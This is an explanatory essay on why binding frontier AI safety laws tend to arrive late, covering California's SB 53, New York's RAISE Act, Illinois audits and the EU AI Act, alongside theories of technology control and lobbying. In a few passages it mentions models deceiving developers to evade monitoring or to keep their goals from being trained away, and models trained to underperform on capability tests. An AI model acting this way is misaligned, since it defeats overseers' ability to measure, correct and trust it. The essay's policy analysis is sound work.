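# Why laws on frontier AI safety are hard to pass before a threat is imminent

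## What frontier AI regulation is, and what it means to act early

Frontier AI regulation is binding law aimed at the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Frontier" means whichever models lead the field at a given time, so a model can drop off the frontier because better ones come out. Most of these laws target catastrophic risk, roughly mass casualties or very large damage, and leave problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software to other statutes.

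Legislators define frontier AI by proxies that a court could measure, because "the best models" is too vague for a statute. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's 2026 comparison of frontier rules. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two. These counts are uncertain. All three models come from xAI and OpenAI, yet the Washington Examiner's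 *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the firms that a similar Illinois law covers.

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's list is longer and includes violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

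### Kinds of rule, from light to heavy

Rules for frontier developers differ mostly in how many decisions they leave to the developer, and transparency duties leave the most. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it checks models for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Because the developer picks the thresholds, a firm with an undemanding framework can comply in full. It violates the law if it publishes no framework, breaks its own commitments or misleads people about them.

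New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require that harm has already happened. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), for example, counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt as a result. Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

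In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the work. Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and the yearly audits start on January 1, 2028. California has since set up a scheme for independent assessors, which *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes as voluntary. The usual argument for audits is that companies should not "grade their own homework", which CSIS takes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

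Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, a liability rule would let the hospital claim damages from the company that built the model as well as from whoever was running the agent. New York's act creates no private right to sue, though it leaves remedies under existing law unchanged. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). It is debatable whether liability belongs above audits on the ladder, because its cost could range from very little for a careful or lucky developer to bankruptcy for an unlucky one.

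Licensing reverses the default by requiring a developer to get permission before it goes ahead. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. A current proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, pursues the idea indirectly. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would halt the building of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that, among other things, has the federal government review and approve AI products before release. New York's act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is not a licence, because the act gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete filing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a firm right at the $500 million revenue threshold that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000 in daily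 fines, less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue.

The strongest measures are powers to stop a model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such clause in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. New York's governor has since raised the idea of requiring a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is milder. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The US federal government has so far used export controls instead. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and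 Fable.

### What counts as early

Early regulation means binding rules enacted before the harm they address has happened or is plainly about to happen. This excludes voluntary promises such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty AI companies signed in May 2024. The date that matters is when the law passes, even if nobody has to obey it until later. Whether a law is early also depends on the particular harm it addresses, so a law against events that kill more than fifty people can still be early after an AI agent has broken into a company's servers.

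Foreseeing a risk, facing imminent harm and suffering that harm are three different stages, though people often confuse them. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Once the developer's tests show this ability, someone has foreseen the risk. Harm becomes imminent when a particular person gets working instructions and starts buying equipment, and it has occurred when people fall ill. Legislators act early if they pass a law based on the test results alone. New York's statute attaches a different duty to each stage. Developers must have a framework for "foreseeable" risks, report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an "imminent" risk of death, and report the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk once harm results.

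The line between foreseen and imminent is hard to place, and much of the disagreement about timing is about where it falls. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted release to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself across major operating systems. The facts fit the view that harm was imminent, since the ability existed and other developers would presumably reach it too. They also fit the view that harm was merely foreseeable, since access was restricted and nobody had yet used the model to cause a disaster. The White House briefly considered some form of government review before release, then in June settled on an order that lets companies choose whether to give the government early access.

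### Where a rule can stall

A bill can fail at enactment, the stage at which a legislature passes it and a governor or president signs it. This is the kind of failure that makes the news, and SB 1047 is the standard example. A law can also stall after it is signed.

Most statutes need detailed rules. An agency writes these through rulemaking, which turns a general duty into specific ones. New York's act authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations "as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting duties that the legislature did not spell out, which take effect only if the office adopts them.

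Standards are technical documents that describe what counts as competent testing or adequate security. California and New York both require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Where no good standard exists, developers have little to incorporate. The EU has met the same difficulty. Its AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate their models and mitigate risks but, as CSIS points out, gives no detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice fills the gap for the companies that sign it.

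Enforcement comes last and needs people and money. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, about six weeks before the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The penalties are modest for large AI developers. California's are up to $1 million per violation, and New York's are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

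The value of passing a law early depends partly on when it takes effect. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law, in March 2026. The final text changes the date to January 1, 2027. By the definition above, the act is as early as it was before, but developers have nine more months before they must comply.

### What binds developers in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | What binds frontier developers | Date |
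|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53: published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Nothing yet; the RAISE Act will add frameworks, 72-hour reports and registration | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 |
| US federal | No frontier safety statute; the order on early access to models is voluntary | Order of June 2026 |
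| United Kingdom | No frontier safety statute; the King's Speech promised legislation | Promise of July 17, 2024 |

California's date follows from the signing and start dates of SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) records the signing on September 29, 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) gives the start date. New York's official code, as published in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists the whole article as effective on January 1, 2027. The EU date comes from Article 113 of the AI Act.

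The federal row is empty because Congress has not enacted a statute, though many bills have been introduced. Steptoe's selective tracker runs to many pages, but on August 3, 2026 it listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images published without consent. Six weeks later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The members elected in November seem keener to regulate. However, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that whatever they pass will have to survive a veto from a president who wants light-touch regulation.

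### The argument that strong rules come late

Why expect strong rules to arrive late? The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Clear evidence of danger comes late, sometimes only with the harm itself.
2. The companies that would pay for strong rules are better organised than the public that would benefit.
3. Many people and institutions can block or weaken a bill.
4. Political parties divide over the issue.
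5. Legislative procedure and technical standards take years.
6. Each country fears that if it acts alone, others will overtake it.
7. Therefore strong rules rarely precede an imminent threat.

Any one of the first six premises could delay a law without the others, so refuting one, such as the premise about parties, makes the conclusion only somewhat less likely. This structure also makes the argument suspiciously hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any law that passes as a weak one. To prevent this, "strong" needs a definition fixed in advance. A reasonable threshold is outside audits, with audits, liability, licensing and powers to stop a model counted as strong, and transparency and incident reporting counted as weak.

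California and New York have passed frontier AI laws early, so the simpler claim that nothing passes early is false. With the line drawn there, though, these laws don't contradict the seventh statement. The California State Assembly's committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed SB 1047. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law mostly copied what the leading companies already did.

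Illinois is harder to reconcile with the argument. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state's House of Representatives unanimously passed an act that requires audits. This is evidence against the premises about blocking and about parties, at least in one state. A defender of the argument could reply that the vote came weeks after the Mythos release, when the threat may have looked close, and that the act requires no audits before 2028. The first reply depends on where one draws the line between a foreseen threat and an imminent one. The second concedes that the law can be enacted and shifts the argument to whether it will be enforced.

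The EU is probably the best counterexample. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, well before Mythos, with compulsory risk mitigation and the recall power in Article 93. The Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, though its fines for providers of general-purpose models were set to start in August 2026, a year after the duties. Because of the Act, the conclusion can claim only that governments rarely pass such laws early, and another law or two like it from a large jurisdiction would make even that claim hard to defend.

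Evidence that legislators could have passed strong rules but thought light ones were better would weaken the explanation without changing the pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If most of the legislators who voted for SB 53 agreed, then the law is modest because they thought it should be, and the six obstacles explain less than they seem to.

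If laws on frontier AI safety are hard to pass because no threat is imminent, they should become easier to pass once a threat is plainly close. Mythos alarmed the White House enough for it to consider compulsory review, yet the result was a voluntary scheme. One case doesn't settle the question, but if strong rules keep failing after similar scares, the lack of an imminent threat was not the obstacle.

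## Evidence of danger arrives late

The first reason to expect late rules is that clear evidence of a technology's dangers tends to come late. The best-known form of this old observation is the Collingridge dilemma, from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and can still change it. These two conditions rarely hold together. While a technology is young and easy to change, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant control, and once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes this passage and retells his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built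 and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

Collingridge wrote in this passage that early knowledge of harm is too limited to justify control. His claim allows for people suspecting harm from the start, which readers often overlook. This fits frontier AI well. California and New York already name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in their statutes, but people disagree about how much regulation those fears justify.

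The control problem comes from entrenchment, in which other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a technology until changing it disrupts them all. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features Collingridge found in inflexible technologies such as nuclear power: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this list only in part. Its data centres match it closely, but a company can withdraw a model quickly. The company can't so easily withdraw what its customers have built on the model, or a copy of the weights someone has already taken.

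### Writing rules for abilities nobody has seen

A legislature that acts early has to describe a danger before anyone has seen it, in words that a court can apply. For example, some experiments suggest that an advanced model might deceive its developers to stop them from training away its goals. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that researchers dispute whether these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and that nobody has settled how to measure such tendencies or which of them should cause alarm. To write a law on "deceptive models", legislators would have to answer a scientific question that is still open. Their task is harder because such a tendency would probably emerge during training, when a model's abilities are most difficult to establish.

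Legislators could watch for outward signs instead, but in *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, Leicht doubts that any sign is both early and reliable. Investment in chips is visible early, but the same chips can run almost any kind of AI, so tracking it would not have revealed the shift to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Effects on jobs, growth and accidents are better evidence, and they would be an adequate guide if abilities improved gradually. But if a small improvement suddenly makes a system far more useful or dangerous, these effects appear too late for legislators to prepare.

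The Mythos case suggests that evidence of danger sometimes arrives before any disaster. How much notice it gives depends on how fast everyone else catches up with the leading developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. If that is right, the leading developers' current capabilities give about a year's notice of what many other people will be able to do.

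### Why prevented harm earns little credit

Even a legislator who trusts the early evidence has a weak political reason to act on it. Suppose a legislature requires audits in 2027 and no AI catastrophe has happened by 2035. Voters can't tell whether the audits prevented one or none was ever coming, but they can see the drawbacks, such as a product that came out late. If the legislature does nothing and a catastrophe follows, whoever holds office by then may get the blame.

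Leicht argues that lawmakers have little incentive to pass laws whose duties start only when AI reaches some technical threshold. They want to show that they have relieved a public worry, but such a law does nothing for years by design, and may never do anything. He thinks this matters less when the public isn't following an issue, because legislators can then focus on the outcome alone. His argument is plausible but unproven, since it relies on incentives rather than data about voters.

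*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes nearly the opposite bias. Dickinson, a law professor, describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate against it. His examples include the printing press and the elevator. Politicians gain by responding to fear, even when it is excessive. The two views are compatible if legislators respond to public fear rather than expected harm. They would then underreact to dangers that are hard to picture and overreact to vivid ones.

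Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that strict safety rules for aviation and nuclear power meet no significant political opposition in principle, because everybody understands how bad the worst outcome would be. People argue over the details. Safety rules for frontier AI don't yet have that support, partly because people still disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible.

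### How long can a legislature afford to wait?

A worked example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that, without a rule, there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $300 billion of damage, and that a well-aimed rule would prevent it. The rule costs $2 billion a year in compliance and lost products. A mistaken rule costs the same and has no benefit. Let W be the warning time, from the first evidence that would persuade a legislature to the attack. Let L be the time it takes to enact a rule and put it into practice, here three years.

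Once in force, a well-aimed rule prevents an expected $6 billion of damage a year (2% of $300 billion). Even so, the legislature need not hurry if W is five years, because it can wait for the warning and still have the rule ready two years before the attack. About four decades in five would pass without an attack, and a country that had legislated at the start of such a decade would have spent $14 billion by the end of it on seven years of a rule it did not need.

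If W is one year, the rule arrives two years after the attack, so waiting protects against that attack no better than never legislating. The choice is then between paying $2 billion a year and accepting an expected loss of $6 billion a year.

In practice nobody knows W in advance, or whether a rule written today would address the right danger. Let s be the chance that W turns out shorter than L, and a the chance that an early rule is well aimed. With p for the yearly chance of attack, D for the damage and C for the yearly cost of the rule, acting early is better when:

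s × a × p × D > C

This assumes that a legislature with enough warning can fix a bad rule in time. It also leaves out the burden of the rule that a waiting country will eventually pass, which biases the result slightly towards waiting.

| Warning time (W) | Chance the early rule is well aimed | Yearly damage that only early action prevents | Yearly cost of the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
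| Five years | 100% | $0 | $2 billion | Wait |
| One year | 100% | $6 billion | $2 billion | Act early |
| One or five years, equally likely | 100% | $3 billion | $2 billion | Act early |
| One or five years, equally likely | 50% | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | Wait |

The result in the last row depends on the size of the disaster. If the damage were $3 trillion instead of $300 billion, early action would prevent an expected $15 billion a year, and the result would reverse. People who disagree about regulating early often disagree only about p and D.

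The evidence about W and L is better. If an ability appears in frontier models about a year before it spreads, W is about one year for dangers that arise from the spread. L can be estimated from recent laws. In California, fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the date its weaker successor took effect. In Illinois, audits start almost eighteen months after the governor signed the act. Technical standards can take even longer. W is therefore probably shorter than L for this kind of danger, at least for rules as strong as audits.

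### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that an early rule may target the wrong thing. In Leicht's account, this happened with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed mainly at systems in use, such as software for a particular task. When general-purpose models became the centre of the field, legislators added a late provision for them with thresholds based on training compute. Developers then found that models improve when they get more computing power while answering, which training thresholds do not measure, and the Code of Practice had to compensate for that gap.

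SB 1047 would have had the same problem. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. The laws that did pass may have the same problem. CSIS's rough count of models above the American compute threshold included none from Anthropic, although selected users already had access to Mythos.

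A mistaken rule does more harm when legislators can't easily fix it. Lawmakers face their own Collingridge dilemma, because they can change a bill freely only before anyone knows its effects. Dickinson describes how rules "ossify" when updating them takes so much procedure that agencies stop trying, which leaves outdated rules in force. This weakens the worked example's assumption that a legislature can repair a bad rule once the warning comes, and is another argument against acting early.

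Early rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. If an audit cost a hypothetical $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close. A high compute threshold would exempt the start-up at first, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

A rule might also delay the benefits of AI. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, points to drug discovery, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, where the gains are arriving now. A patient who dies because a safety rule delayed a drug by a year never learns that the rule was responsible. Such losses are as invisible as the disasters that a good rule prevents, so politicians have little incentive to consider either. The losses from delay belong in C, which could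 be far more than the $2 billion in the example.

Dickinson thinks legislators could not learn enough to weigh all this, and borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of what they would need to know consists of people's particular circumstances and preferences, which nobody can collect in one place and which people often discover only when they have to choose. Dickinson notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, after at least a century of interest in the question, so he sees little reason to expect wise laws about generative AI. He would rely mostly on existing general law, such as fraud and tort law (the right to sue over a wrongful injury), and let courts adapt it case by case.

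Koonin's main objection is that limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and special materials that inspectors can find. From outside, an AI training run looks like any other large computing job, the methods are public, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. He adds that states tend to abandon promises that reduce their power, and that AI's benefits would turn doctors, farmers and programmers against any lasting restraint. A national law can therefore make the companies within its borders more open and accountable but can't hold back AI worldwide. In the worked example, if two thirds of the danger came from developers abroad, the damage prevented in the second row would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion, and early action would only break even.

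Ball agrees that the frontier needs safeguards but does not want a central government regulator to design them. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress may underfund even a popular one, as he says has happened to the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. He instead proposes private governance, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Because the bodies would compete, they could try different standards, and one body's mistake would not bind the whole industry.

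### Replies to the case for waiting

Parson's reply is probably the most useful, because it separates the cases where the dilemma is severe from those where it isn't. Even a disruptive technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Its pollution is made of the same chemical elements as any other, so regulators often understand the pollution before they understand the technology. Governments have controlled many such risks well, though usually after a delay. They have done worse where the way of causing harm was new, as with CFCs, a class of industrial chemicals that chemists discovered in the 1970s destroy ozone. They have also struggled where the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, and where the technology is hard to define, as Parson says artificial intelligence is.

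The argument that early laws will cover the wrong things is weaker against rules on biological weapons than against rules on loss of control. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, the harm follows a route that biologists know well, so legislators can already require developers to test for that help. Much less is known about how a model that escaped its developer's control would cause harm, so a rule written today is more likely to cover the wrong things.

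Croy makes the related point that knowledge grows gradually. Nobody in 1908 could predict what cars would do to the air, but forecasters in 1990 could say a good deal about electric cars. Legislators usually have partial knowledge, so they can ask whether they know enough to justify a rule of a given cost. A cheap rule needs less evidence than an expensive one.

Dickinson's example of alcohol is also a reason not to wait. If a century of data has not settled the question about alcohol, a legislature that waits for certainty about AI could wait forever. Dickinson relies on the courts, but they are better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes. Judges refine general law by deciding many cases, and a catastrophe might provide only one, after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit does encourage care beforehand, but damages larger than a company could pay add no further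 incentive.

One answer to Koonin is that frontier development is fairly visible, even if AI development in general is not. Ball describes the most advanced chips as among the most difficult products to make in human history, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Koonin's example of a laboratory in a bedroom applies to models some way behind the frontier. A law that covers a handful of companies can reach many of the places where new abilities first appear, though falling costs mean that it provides perhaps a year to prepare before those abilities spread. That may be enough time to patch critical software, and Koonin himself wants governments to invest in that kind of resilience.

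Private governance addresses the worry about fixed targets better than a detailed statute would, but it still needs a statute, so it does not avoid the wait for legislation. A developer that considers lawsuits unlikely has little reason to join. Private bodies might also compete for developers by being lenient, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

### Designs meant to escape the dilemma

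Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. The objection limits how far any design can meet Collingridge's standard, but some designs come closer than others. In the worked example, a design can lengthen W, shorten L, improve a rule's aim or reduce the cost of a mistaken rule.

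| Design | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency first | Part of the prediction problem: earlier warning at low cost | The control problem: no power to act on the warning |
| Duties triggered by a measured capability | Part of the control problem: the rule exists before the danger does | The prediction problem: somebody must choose and measure the capability |
| Rules on companies instead of models | Part of the prediction problem: no guess about which kind of model will be dangerous | What to require of the companies, and dangers from smaller developers |
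| Sunset clauses | Entrenchment of a mistaken rule | Both problems, as far as the technology is concerned |
| Standing emergency powers | Most of the control problem: a response within days | The prediction problem, and the risk of misuse |
| Bills drafted in advance | A small part of the control problem: drafting time | Votes, detailed rules and standards |

Transparency rules have the widest support, including from people who otherwise prefer to wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now, and Koonin proposes that developers keep records of their safety tests and incidents for a government body. How much warning this gives depends on what companies must report. New York's incident reports mostly come after harm has happened, too late to lengthen W by much. Koonin also warns that such duties can turn into "compliance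 theater". Leicht objects that campaigners who call AI the riskiest technology ever and then ask for minimal disclosure rules give politicians little reason to join them.

A law with a capability trigger might require outside audits once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The legislature would do the slow work in advance, and the rule would put little burden on developers until a model reached that threshold. The main weakness is the difficulty of measuring the capability. Leicht argues that a trigger will be either vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, or specific enough to game. A developer could train a model to underperform on the test that activates the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a company has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new duties. A separate duty to test would help, ideally with somebody other than the developer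 running the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to particular companies rather than particular models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators can follow it more easily. The approach can also cover conduct that no test of a model would reveal, such as careless protection of a secret training method. A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts already deal with this in banking and labour law. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it. California's law already partly follows this approach, since its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue, but it still uses a compute threshold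 to decide which models count.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A mistaken rule then does less harm, because opponents don't need to find the votes to repeal it, but a good rule can also lapse, whether or not the danger has passed. Parson argues that rules made under deep uncertainty must allow authorities to tighten them as well as loosen them, and a sunset clause by itself only loosens. A scheduled review with power to amend in either direction would be better, though it would move decisions from elected legislators to experts, a drawback Parson acknowledges.

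A standing emergency power lets an official act at once under an existing law. The US government did something like this when it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable without a new statute. If L falls from three years to a few days, even a short warning becomes useful, and waiting becomes wise in most cases where it was reckless before. But somebody still has to notice the danger in time, and an order to withdraw a model achieves little after thieves have copied its weights. An official who can stop a model on thin evidence can also stop one to punish a company, and Dickinson counts selective enforcement among the main dangers of technology-specific law.

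Drafting a bill in advance is the easiest of these designs, because anyone can do it without a vote, and the most limited. Leicht argues that politicians are more willing to champion a problem when somebody hands them a solution, so a ready draft may help create support as well as save time. It saves only drafting time, however, and drafts go out of date. A bill written in 2023 around training compute would have needed rewriting after o1 was released. The other designs need a legislature to act while the danger is still in doubt, when the companies that would have to comply can already estimate what it would cost them.

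## A few companies bear the costs and the public shares the benefits

A company that expects to pay for a safety rule has a reason to fight it long before most people have heard of it. The people the rule would protect may have far more at stake in total, but they rarely organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson argued that large groups usually don't band together to pursue a common interest, even when every member would gain. Many political scientists had assumed they would. If a campaign for safer AI succeeds, everybody is safer, including people who contributed nothing. Each person therefore does best by letting others contribute, which economists call free riding. If everyone reasons this way, the campaign never starts.

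### A $3 billion benefit without a lobby

Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits would total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion, so a legislature that considered only total costs and benefits would pass it. Suppose also that either side can run a $20 million campaign that shifts the chance of passage by 20 percentage points in its favour.

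A company that raises its chance of avoiding a $200 million cost by 20 percentage points gains $40 million in expected value, so it could pay for the whole $20 million campaign by itself and still come out $20 million ahead. The opposing campaign is worth $600 million to the public, thirty times what it costs, but only $2 to each citizen. A citizen who gives it $10 pays for one two-millionth of it and gets back about one ten-thousandth of a cent in expected benefit, so no citizen has a financial reason to contribute.

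Olson's condition for a member to act alone is roughly:

F × V > C

V is the value of success to the whole group, F is the share of it that goes to one member, and C is the cost of acting. For the companies, V is $200 million (20% of $1 billion) and F is one fifth, so V × F is $40 million, which is more than the $20 million cost. For the public, V is three times larger, but F is one in 300 million. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay alone, and "latent" if no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others.

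Latent groups can still organise if they force people to pay, as some unions do, or offer something only members get, such as cheap insurance. Small groups also have some trouble with free riding. If one of the five companies pays for the campaign, the other four gain $160 million without paying, so each might wait for another to go first. But five companies can negotiate directly, and a trade association can divide the bill among them.

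The United States passed a great many consumer and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s. This makes the theory less convincing, because it also implies that such laws hardly ever pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained these laws in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking how people perceive both the costs and the benefits of a policy.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
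|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody must act for an unorganised public, as with car safety |
| Costs spread over many | Client politics: an organised group wins a favour that few others notice, as with a farm subsidy | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides, as with old-age pensions |

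A frontier safety rule mostly fits what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. His "entrepreneur" is someone who makes the public care, often by using a scandal, and whose reward is something other than money. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. Such people make early regulation possible but unreliable, because it depends on a capable campaigner turning up with a vivid example. Campaigners have few such examples before a risk has materialised.

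The fight over data centres belongs in a different part of the table. Residents near a planned site expect it to raise their electricity bills, make noise and use local water, so they have the kind of stake that Olson thought would lead people to act. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. Support for those measures may not carry over to a law on biological weapons or loss of control, where no neighbourhood has more to lose than any other.

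### When large companies want the rule

Olson's reasoning also supports the opposite worry, that companies will get rules they like. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A government can give an industry things it can't easily get otherwise, above all protection from new competitors. In return, the industry can offer votes and campaign money, while customers, who each lose only a little, don't organise. This is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

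In the invented example, suppose the rule also keeps out start-ups that would have taken $300 million of profit from each of the five companies. Each company now gains a net $100 million from the rule and should lobby for it, even though the rule's text and safety benefit haven't changed. Dickinson relies on this mechanism, citing both Olson and Stigler, when he warns that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

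Sam Peltzman, also an economist, corrected Stigler in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). A politician wants support from customers as well as companies, so no industry gets everything. In his model, support M falls as the price p rises and rises with the industry's profit π, which itself depends on the price. The politician raises the price until the support lost from customers by a further small increase equals the support gained from the industry:

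−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The resulting price lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price. A similar balance could apply to safety rules, with strictness in place of price. A legislator would tighten a bill until adding another clause would lose as much support from companies as it gained from voters. The model would then predict weak laws rather than none, with stricter laws as voters care more. California's SB 53 fits that prediction, but a sincere preference for light rules could also explain the law.

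### How to tell obstruction from capture

In both obstruction and capture, companies lobby hard and the public loses out, so heavy spending on lobbying doesn't show which is happening. Other evidence should differ between the two.

| What to look at | Obstruction | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the largest companies ask for | No rule, delay or a voluntary scheme | Duties with high fixed costs, or licences |
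| Who opposes the bill | The largest companies | Start-ups and their investors |
| Exemptions for small developers | The largest companies don't mind them | The largest companies fight them |
| Share prices when the bill passes | The largest companies lose value | They gain value relative to smaller rivals |
| After the law passes | They seek repeal or weak enforcement | They defend it |

A company may also support a rule because it believes the danger is real. The best evidence of this would be if it supported a rule that costs it more than its rivals. A rule that matches a company's wishes is not enough to establish capture, a point that Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter.

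People in the field have used "capture" more loosely. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly about companies securing no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. The first two count as obstruction in the table above. Fifteen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and 9 the management of information. These figures are counts of how many interviewees raised each channel, so they are weak evidence of how much influence it had. The study also predates the industry's large election funds.

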